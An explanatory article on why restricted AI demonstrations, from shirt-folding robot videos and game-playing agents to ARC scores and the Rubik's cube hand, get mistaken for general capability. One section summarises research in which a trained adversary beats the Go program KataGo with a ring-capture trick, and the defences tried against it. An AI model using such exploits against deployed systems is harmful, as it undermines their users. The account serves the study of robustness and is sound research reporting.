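# How AI demonstrations under restricted conditions come to be read as general capability

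## What is a restricted-condition demonstration, and what can it show?

In artificial intelligence, a demonstration is any public showing of a system's performance. It may be a live match against a human champion, a video, an evaluator's test, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Forecasters, officials and the general public get much of their idea of what AI can do from demonstrations. Every demonstration takes place under particular conditions, and the success is often more widely known than the conditions.

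Suppose a company publishes a forty-second video in which a two-armed robot lifts a crumpled shirt from a table, folds it neatly and lays it on a pile. One viewer concludes that the robot can fold shirts, and another concludes that it could do the laundry.

A restricted condition is a feature of a test that makes it differ from the setting the audience has in mind, so the same video can be restricted for one viewer and not for another. A video of shirt folding may show everything that matters to a factory manager who has one model of shirt to fold, at one table, all day, but it would leave out a great deal for a parent thinking of the laundry basket at home. General capability is the ability to succeed across the varied tasks and settings that a claim covers or implies, beyond those in the test. It therefore depends on the claim. "Folds shirts", for example, implies far less than "does laundry".

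### Eight kinds of condition

| Kind of condition | What it covers | What might lie behind the shirt video |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Which tasks the system faces, and how many variants of them | One model of shirt in one size; no trousers, no sheets |
| Environment | The place of the test and the state it is in | A bare table under studio lights, with nobody walking past |
| Interface to the world | The form in which the system receives information and acts | Printed markers on the cloth that give away the position of each sleeve |
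| Time and computing budget | How long the system may take, and how much computation it may use | Ten minutes of folding, which an editor sped up |
| Human help | Anything a person does that the system would otherwise have to do | Teleoperation, which is control of a robot by a person at a distance |
| Absence of opposition | Whether anyone works against the system | No toddler pulling at the sleeve |
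| Scoring rule | What counts as success | A fold that looks neat from the camera's side |
| Selection of the attempt shown | How the publisher picked this attempt from all those made | The one clean fold in thirty tries |

The kinds overlap, but most have well-documented counterparts. For restricted environments, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, complains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Brooks is not neutral, since his current company supplies warehouse robots of a different design, but he has experience with homes, where an earlier company of his put 55 million cleaning robots. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* he distinguishes more generally between closed and open worlds. Chess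 is closed because the rules fix every piece that can be on the board, while a road is open because drivers have to cope with things that each appear rarely, such as tornadoes, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. A bare table with one shirt is closer to a closed world than a family's laundry is.

In a widely reported result from late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recounts that the computing cost nearly $5,000 per puzzle, well beyond the limits of the official contest. The model also received each grid as rows of numbers, because no model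 of the time did well on the pictures. The score was genuine, but it measured performance on number grids with a high budget, and a reader who pictured a machine looking at coloured squares would have misunderstood the test.

The scoring method also mattered. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of the same sort and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When models produced the right grid, they also stated the correct, intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Testers who score only the grid can't see this difference.

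Human help may be visible only to the company that supplies it. Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, but Brooks points out that remote staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. People can also help without knowing it. In 1904 a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and an official study judged the ability genuine. By 1907, according to Mitchell, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans was taking cues from the questioner's face, since the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or hid his face.

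Opposition is easy to overlook when the task is folding a shirt, because nobody is trying to make the robot fail. A fraudster or an opponent in a game looks for the system's weak points and returns to them, so a failure that is rare in a test without an adversary can become common. Finally, selection happens after testing. A company that films enough attempts will have a clean one to publish even if its robot usually folds badly.

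### Three claims that one success may support

People may take a video of a robot folding a shirt as evidence for three different claims: that the robot folded a shirt once, that it folds shirts reliably, and that it folds them in varied settings.

Even the claim that the robot did the folding once can be wrong. To support it, the company would have to show uncut footage at true speed and state who or what controlled the arms. Otherwise a viewer cannot tell whether the robot was acting on its own or a person with a headset was controlling it. The dispute over Clever Hans was similar: the horse's taps were real, but people disagreed about what produced them. Pfungst settled the question by removing the suspected help, and the performance collapsed. Once established, though, a single success is important evidence because it refutes the claim that the task cannot be done at all.

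Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task, measured by counting successes and failures over many tries. Brooks is describing reliability when he calls a solid demonstration "one that works again and again". Reliability matters more when a job requires more repetitions. A robot that folds 90% of shirts correctly, each independently of the last, folds five in a row correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and a basket of twenty only 12% of the time.

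AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, and tests of them still usually run each task only once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead ran each task five times, on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used one benchmark that covered general assistance, such as web browsing and handling files, and another that simulated customer service. They measured consistency by taking the share *p* of successful runs on each task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the measure makes sense only alongside the plain success rate. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger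 ones.

Two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability broadly, so their overall score also includes robustness to faults and rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. They tested agents on two benchmarks, with one tool setup for each, and left out deliberate attacks. The finding therefore covers only a fairly narrow range of tasks, under conditions where no one is trying to make the agent fail.

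The claim about varied settings concerns external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A thousand clean folds at one table are excellent evidence that the robot is reliable there, but almost no evidence of external validity. Testing external validity requires changing the conditions, preferably one at a time so that the cause of a failure is easier to identify. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort the changes that matter for a robot into three kinds: visual, semantic and behavioural. With the shirt, a visual change might be a patterned tablecloth, a semantic change an instruction in different words, and a behavioural change a heavier fabric that requires different movements. They call current practice the "Wild West", in which each group measures its own kind of generalisation,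 often in settings that others can hardly reproduce. In their case studies, openly available robot models often struggled with semantic changes, even though developers had first trained them on language data from across the internet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI. Results in pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. A system can also have reliability without breadth, or the reverse. For example, a robot might fold shirts perfectly in one room and nowhere else, or manage only about half the shirts in every house it enters.

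### Performance and competence

Brooks gave an influential explanation of why viewers move so readily from the one shirt to the whole laundry in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017; also published as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*). He distinguishes performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is ability across the wider set of related tasks. People routinely infer competence from performance. If a hardware store employee sends a customer who wants electrical fittings to the garden tools, the customer will ask somebody else about bathroom fixtures. This habit serves people well with one another, and Mercier (2026) describes a growing body of work in which people's estimates of others' competence come close to rational inference from limited evidence. According to Brooks, the mistake is to apply the same habit to machines. When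 people hear that a system has performed a task, they credit it with the competence that a person who performed the task would have.

Brooks's main example is a photograph. A person who says that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far one flies, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of these questions. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) had already made the same argument about chess programs, which beat every human player but could not explain to a pupil why one type of move is better than another. Similarly, a person who folds a shirt well can presumably fold a towel and will notice if the shirt is still damp, but a robot that folds the shirt may do neither.

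The Frisbee example is out of date. Chatbots that accept pictures became widely available in 2023 and answer all of those questions, and a success by a general-purpose model is better evidence of related abilities than a success by a 2017 image labeller was. It is hard to say how much better, because the abilities of current models do not cluster the way people's do. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's essay in *The Yale Review*, cites experiments at Apple in which researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Few people who can do the arithmetic would subtract the smaller kiwis, but the researchers reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

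### How conditions can hide ability

Cognitive scientists use the same two words in an older sense that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the capacity behind a single task, and performance is what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, stress that a system can perform well without the competence, like a student who passes by cheating, or perform badly despite having it, like an anxious student who knows the subject but fails. They argue that researchers who study language models look hard for the first kind of case and tend to neglect the second.

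For language models, the equivalent of the student's nerves is usually poor elicitation. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computation and number of attempts that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The same model may fail a problem when testers cut its reasoning short and solve it when they allow more. The prompt matters too. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people outperformed language models at tracking grammatical agreement through nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models matched or beat the human scores. The robot could also perform below its ability if a tester gave it only ten seconds per shirt or covered one of its cameras.

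It is not always clear whether a changed condition has exposed a weakness or created one. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people, or better, on letter puzzles of the form "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *pqrs* become?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet. The models' scores fell sharply while people's held up, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb's group answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a short computer program. On that view, the test had measured counting rather than analogy. A retest with the tool supplied can show which explanation is right about analogy, but it can't show that a product without the tool will work.

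According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin hold that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that, on their account, the success must come under appropriate conditions and must not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers. Whether a system has a capability therefore depends heavily on which conditions count as appropriate. For a forecast or a policy, the sensible choice is the conditions under which people will use the system, including the tools and budgets they are likely to give it.

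### Two opposite errors

A reader of demonstrations can therefore mistake a narrow result for broad ability, or dismiss a result as narrow when the restriction will soon be removed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two similar errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human-like tendencies too easily into a model's output. Anthropodenial, the primatologist Frans de Waal's term, is refusing to see a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. Both are mistakes about a system as it is now, whereas a forecaster also has to judge how long a restriction will last.

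Brooks, who did much to publicise the danger of reading too much into demonstrations, has himself come close to dismissing them too readily. In his *Three Laws* he wrote that large language models "cannot reason at all", and that people who think otherwise will fail badly at predicting how well the technology works. AI systems have since earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so his remark was a poor prediction, whatever one means by reasoning. He was much more accurate about driving. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, and Brooks warned thirty years later that real deployment might still be decades off. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in five major American cities by 2025, 38 years after the van's run, compared with about six years for the Frisbee questions.

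## What did the game-playing agents show, and under which rules?

The rules of matches between people and game-playing programs are on record, so comparing successive matches shows how long each restriction lasted. Between 2015 and 2019, three programs beat leading professionals: AlphaGo at the board game Go, OpenAI Five at the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar at the video game StarCraft II. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaStar. AlphaGo's main restriction lasted five months and most of AlphaStar's lasted less than a year, but OpenAI Five never played professionals with more than 18 of Dota 2's 117 characters available.

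### AlphaGo and the strength of the opponent

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European Go champion, on a full board without a handicap. The restriction was the opponent's strength, as Fan was a professional but hundreds of players ranked above him. He also won two of five informal games at a faster pace.

DeepMind published the result in January 2016. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, studied the games and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0 or 4–1, and many other professionals also expected him to win. In March AlphaGo beat him 4–1. The professionals had probably judged the October program correctly, but Lee faced a version that had been developed for five more months. DeepMind later rated that version about 600 Elo points higher, which means it should beat the October version in about 97% of games.

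### OpenAI Five and the parts of Dota 2 it played

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a map for about 45 minutes, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base. Every player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI trained a neural network by having it play against itself, and used five copies of it as a team.

When OpenAI (2018) announced in June that the system had begun to beat amateur teams, it was playing a heavily restricted version of Dota 2. Both sides had to use the same five heroes. Nobody could turn invisible, summon extra units, create illusions or buy certain items. The rules also excluded wards and Roshan. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* explains that wards let a team see more of the map, and that Roshan is a monster whose death brings the killers a large bonus. Each team also had five invulnerable couriers,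 which carry items to the heroes, instead of a single courier that the enemy can kill. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and that the game with so few heroes was "very different from how Dota is played at world-elite level".

In July OpenAI lifted several restrictions. It allowed wards, Roshan and invisibility, raised the number of heroes to 18, and slowed the system's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to human speed. According to the company, many commenters had expected these improvements to take another year. Any objection to the June result based on the lack of wards and Roshan was out of date after about a month.

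| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | 22–23 August 2018 | 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five for both sides | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Who picked the system's heroes | Fixed in advance | The system; the audience in game three | A third party | The system |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Couriers per team | Five, invulnerable | Five, invulnerable | One, mortal | One, mortal |
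| Summons and illusions | No | No | No | No |
| Opponents | Amateur and semi-professional teams | Players in the top 0.05% | Two teams of top professionals | OG, the reigning world champions |
| Result | Mostly wins | Won 2–1 | Lost both games | Won 2–0 |

The match on 5 August showed how much depended on the choice of heroes. The system estimated a 95% chance of winning the first game after picking its own heroes (OpenAI, 2018). For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it an awkward team, and it estimated a 2.9% chance and lost.

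The system's method of picking heroes also relied on the small pool. It searched through estimates of its chances of winning in all 11 million possible match-ups between two five-hero teams. With 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion match-ups, roughly two billion times as many. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the matches at the time, noted that this method would not work with the full pool, and that the system would need a learned method of drafting instead.

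Later that month, at The International, the game's world championship event in Vancouver, the system lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a group of Chinese stars. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes both teams trapping the bots in situations they could not escape. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) noted that the opponents were much stronger than on 5 August, that a third party had chosen the heroes, and that each side now had one courier instead of five. The five couriers had kept the system's heroes supplied with healing items, which let the heroes attack almost without pause, and the system had trained for only six days without them. OpenAI did not believe that the courier rule had caused the defeats, but because three conditions had changed at once, two games could not show whether it had. The private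 record does suggest that the strength of the opposition mattered, because on 9 August the system had already lost two games out of three to the professionals of Team Secret with the extra couriers still in place.

According to the same post, using a single courier removed the last major restriction separating the matches from what most professionals consider "Real Dota". The pool was still limited to 18 heroes, and two months earlier the company had said that this kind of limit changed the elite game a great deal.

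After about eight times as much training, OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also lists ten private games against three professional teams between October and February, all of which the system won. Under the agreed rules, it was playing at the highest professional level.

Those rules still left out 100 heroes, along with items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought the items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier. The system also received the state of the game as lists of numbers, so at every step it had information that a person has to click around the map to find. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much, since the system had no information that a person could not obtain.

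OpenAI tried to enlarge the pool of heroes. OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of players, too low for a match against champions. Berner and colleagues were more optimistic. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes ran only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suggested that a full-scale system might need only about 20% more training time. However, the experiment covered only the earliest stage of learning, and the difficulty with 25 heroes had come later, when the system had to learn to play the new heroes as well as those it already played superbly. OpenAI then retired the system as a competitor, so no one found out how much training the full game would have required.

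### What 99.4% was a percentage of

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system in an event called the Arena to see whether people could find a trick that reliably beat it. Berner and colleagues report that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, losing 42.

In 3,140 of those wins, the human players had left before the end. Counting these games as wins is reasonable because people often quit when they are losing, though Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the system won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so excluding them changes the win rate little. Assuming that people would have won every game they abandoned is absurd, but even then the system's rate would have been 56%. Readers can work out these rates only because the paper gives the counts.

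Press reports mixed the figures up. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins and a victory rate of 99.4%, which combines the numerator of one calculation with the result of another. Its headline also turns a share of games into a share of players, as does Clayton's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*. Berner and colleagues make the same mistake in one sentence of their paper. The nearest correct figure is 99.1%, the share of teams that never won a game (all but 29 of 3,193). The shares of games and teams are close because most teams played only a few games. If every team had played a hundred games and won one, the system would have won 99% of games but lost to every team once.

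Both articles state further down the page that the game was limited to 18 of 115 heroes, but neither headline mentions the limit. The title of OpenAI's own announcement, "OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions", doesn't mention it either. Someone who saw only the titles would reasonably have assumed the game was ordinary Dota 2.

The Arena was a better test of robustness than a match against champions, because thousands of people were looking for weaknesses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the press that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. But the event lasted only four days, and GamesBeat reports that one team won ten games. Irpan quotes an interview in which the OG player N0tail had said, after his team's defeat, that OG would surely take one game in five and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty.

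### AlphaStar, before and after the camera

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time. Players choose one of three "races" with different units, and they see only the area around their own forces, one screenful at a time. In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. In its January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind said the matches took place "without any game restrictions".

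The matches used the game's own rules, without the simplifications earlier StarCraft programs had required, but DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to play only one race, against that same race, on one map. TLO normally played a different race. AlphaStar could also see every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. It made fewer actions per minute on average than either man, but DeepMind clarified five days later that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. DeepMind also used a different agent from its trained pool in each game, so a professional who spotted a weakness in one game could not count on finding it in the next.

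DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition match. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and in the company's internal ratings, the camera version was almost level with a version that saw everything. DeepMind concluded that better strategy, rather than the interface or faster clicking, explained the December wins. One defeat of an undertrained prototype is too little evidence to show whether the wide view or better strategy won those earlier games.

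DeepMind gave a stronger answer in October 2019, in a second announcement under the same main title, *AlphaStar* (2019). Most of the objections to the December matches, played ten months earlier, no longer applied. AlphaStar now played all three races, used a camera, and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, a limit DeepMind had worked out with TLO. It played anonymously on the game's official server, which chose the maps and opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the accompanying *Nature* paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the final version played 30 games with each race and was rated in the game's top league, above 99.8% of ranked players.

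The claim made for AlphaStar changed as the conditions widened. In December it swept one of the world's best players in a narrow setting. The following October it reached the top league in the full game, a lower standard than beating one of the best players. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues say their anonymous games did not measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, so N0tail's question about OpenAI Five was also open for AlphaStar.

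### Adversarial play against KataGo

KataGo, released in 2019, is an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors and plays far above human level. By 2022, professionals had used it for years as a practice partner and to analyse games. That year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond to a position, but it could not read the network's weights, and during games it could only make legal moves.

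The first attack was easy to discount. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules computer programs use, and it worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. A simple patch stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the threat only a move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat the adversary. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of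 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer then added ring-shaped positions to the program's training. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table gives results for ring attacks that the researchers trained or retrained against each version. A version plays ordinary games better when it examines more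 positions per move.

| Version under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
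| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence blocked nearly all the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks generally became harder to find. One attack on the nine-round version won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too. None of their defended programs reached that point, and all still made losing blunders that a human player would avoid.

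KataGo therefore plays better than any human in ordinary games, but not against someone who has practised this one trick. Ordinary matches had not exposed the flaw because strong opponents try to play good Go, and the trick is a bad strategy that happens to defeat one kind of program. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited it in about three years of public use. Since KataGo's flaw went unexploited for that long, four days in the Arena without an easy exploit are weak evidence that OpenAI Five had none.

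## What do robot videos leave out?

The matches described above had published rules, but a robot video doesn't have to come with any. A viewer has to guess who was controlling the machine, how fast it really moved, how much information it already had about the room and how many attempts failed before the one on screen. The makers know all of this and sometimes publish it, though not always where viewers will look.

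### Teleoperation and Tesla's Optimus

In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid robot with the words "Optimus folds a shirt". About 30 minutes later, Samaa TV reported, he added that the robot "cannot yet do this autonomously". A person was operating it remotely. New Atlas' *Busted* reported that the operator's glove was visible in the frame, and that Musk added the note only after viewers objected.

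Musk also revealed a second restriction in the note, where he promised that Optimus would one day fold shirts in "an arbitrary environment", without needing a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it. Even if the robot had been acting on its own, the video would have shown only that it could fold one shirt at one table. Some readers never heard about either restriction. Two days later, The News International's *Elon Musk's Optimus can fold shirt neatly* (2024) still described the robot as folding the shirt "by itself without any help".

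Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt naturally assumes that its software saw the cloth and chose the movements. IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video* reasonably treated Tesla's clip as evidence of dexterity rather than autonomy, since it showed that the arms and fingers could physically do the job. To show autonomy, Tesla would have had to rule out both an operator and a prompter, preferably by letting an outsider watch the whole room.

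A live demonstration rules out editing, sped-up footage and choosing the best take, but spectators may not be able to tell whether a person is controlling the robot unless someone tells them. In October 2024, several Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at the unveiling of Tesla's Cybercab. "Optimus is not a canned video," Musk told the audience, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That was true, but people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely. Fortune (2025) writes that the company did not advertise this, although a voice from at least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." The Los Angeles Times suggested at the time that Tesla may have used operators because Musk had asked for the robots late.

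Robot makers still have a good reason to use teleoperation. Language models learn from existing text, but there is no comparable stock of recorded robot movements, so companies have people steer robots through a task and then train software on the recordings. In IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Video Friday*, the developers of a puppeteering device for humanoids say that demand for such data has made teleoperation increasingly important. *Humanoid robots step up their game* describes operators in factories who use humanoids as puppets to get work done while gathering data for later versions. On this view, a teleoperated shirt fold is an ordinary early step towards an autonomous one. It becomes a problem when viewers think the robot is already folding the shirt autonomously, which proposed labelling rules aim to prevent.

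### Scripts, speed, rooms and failed takes

A robot can also move without an operator and still decide very little. In February 2026 the Chinese company Unitree staged a martial arts performance at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, in which humanoids and human performers moved in sync. A robot can get through a choreographed routine by following a fixed sequence of movements and correcting only its own balance, though viewers might naturally suppose that it is watching its partners and reacting to them. To show that its robots react, a company would have to introduce a change they could not have prepared for, such as a partner stepping out of line.

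Most industrial robots in use follow scripts or human operators, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 review by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI. Scripting works well for a welding arm that repeats one movement thousands of times, because its surroundings never change.

Videos can also hide how slowly a robot works. Viewers tend to assume that it works at the pace they see, but Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. The researchers had trouble judging the speed of a SkildAI robot that put earphones into a charging case, because the playback speed kept changing. A clock in the shot would have shown how long the task took. Rivière and Denain do not regard slowness as the main obstacle to using robots, though. A robot that takes four times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day still does about five hours of human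 work.

A robot's familiarity with the room and its objects is much harder to see. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks. Viewers might still have concluded that it could use keys in general. Showing that would require tests with unfamiliar locks and keys, ideally chosen by an outsider. In a furniture-assembly demonstration from Berkeley, a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had purpose-built handles. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill does not transfer unless the maker explicitly shows that it does.

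Robot videos also leave out failed takes. The key demonstration belonged to a series of difficult tasks in which Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, a rate that a clip of one success doesn't reveal. A maker can address this by publishing the number of attempts and failures, or by filming for much longer. The company Figure released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. An hour of continuous work is far better evidence of reliability than half a minute, even if the company chose which hour to publish, but it doesn't show whether the robot can sort other kinds of package.

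Gizmodo makes a similar distinction, dismissing clips of prancing, cocktail-making robots as "little more than a sizzle reel" but calling a video of robots very slowly putting olive oil into a bag a real achievement. Slow, clumsy footage at least suggests that the maker has not edited out the awkward parts.

### The Rubik's cube hand

In October 2019, OpenAI released an unedited, real-time video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube without human control. The video still started a public argument, largely about what "solving" meant.

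Solving a cube means working out which faces to turn and then turning them. OpenAI's neural networks did only the turning, and a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another moved the fingers, either to bring a new face to the top or to give the top face a quarter turn. OpenAI trained both networks entirely in simulation, varying the simulated cube's size, weight and friction more widely as the networks improved. This was meant to prepare them for a real hand and cube, which they had never encountered, and their partial success with the real ones was the main research result.

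*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers measured the hand's success rate. They gave it a solved cube to scramble, since scrambling takes the same kind of movements as solving and is easier to set up. The full scramble required 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 changes of the top face. In ten trials, their best network completed at least half of the steps six times and all of them twice. OpenAI announced these results as success rates of 60% and 20%.

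Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. All ten trials used the same scramble, which was unusually demanding because it required 26 quarter turns, and almost every cube can be solved in fewer. The hand would probably have done somewhat better on a typical cube.

Both rates also depended on a cube that OpenAI had fitted with sensors to transmit the angle of each face by Bluetooth. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. When cameras supplied the face angles instead, the same network completed half the scramble in two of ten trials and the whole scramble in none.

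OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the video, named the solver and gave the success rates just below the footage. But it did not say that those rates came from the cube with sensors, which it listed as one of several prototypes on the way to a regular cube. A careful reader could therefore have concluded that the hand solved ordinary cubes 20% to 60% of the time.

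Many people did not read as far as the success rates. The Washington Post ran a headline, quoted by The Next Web, saying the hand had "Learned to Solve a Rubik's Cube on its Own", and MIT Technology Review made much the same claim in its title, *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*. The Post later issued a correction explaining that the research was about handling the cube, not solving the puzzle.

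The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI publicity, blamed OpenAI as well as the press. In his 2019 essay for The Gradient, *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he argued that the video and announcement had led many people to think the system had learned which faces to turn. He had earlier suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism".

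*Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) records that Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, acknowledged weaker results without the sensors. When Marcus said that the success rate on a fully scrambled cube without them was zero, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." The paper by Zaremba and his colleagues reports no successes in ten trials. Marcus was right about the published result, although ten failures cannot prove that the hand would never have succeeded.

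The headlines also praised the hand for working out how to solve the cube, which was the easier half of the job. Free software can find the moves for any cube. The Next Web was much more impressed that a robot hand could hold and turn an object without dropping it. OpenAI presented the hand as a step towards general-purpose robots, and showed it still turning faces while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The networks had not trained for any of these conditions, so the tests were evidence of external validity. But Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes and failures in these tests, and they trained each control network for a single task. Marcus's question of whether the system could open a bottle remained unanswered.

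### Robots in unfamiliar settings in 2026

Current robot models cope with new places and tasks far better than the hand could have, and their developers now test for this directly. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's latest model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up, using furniture and wiping up spills. The model followed a much larger share of the instructions than its two predecessors did. Across the paper's experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% on tasks the model had trained on, and ranged from 60% to 80% on tasks that were new to the model or to a particular robot.

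The share of instructions a robot follows overstates how well it does housework, because a job usually needs every step to succeed and occasional failures add up, as with the basket of shirts.

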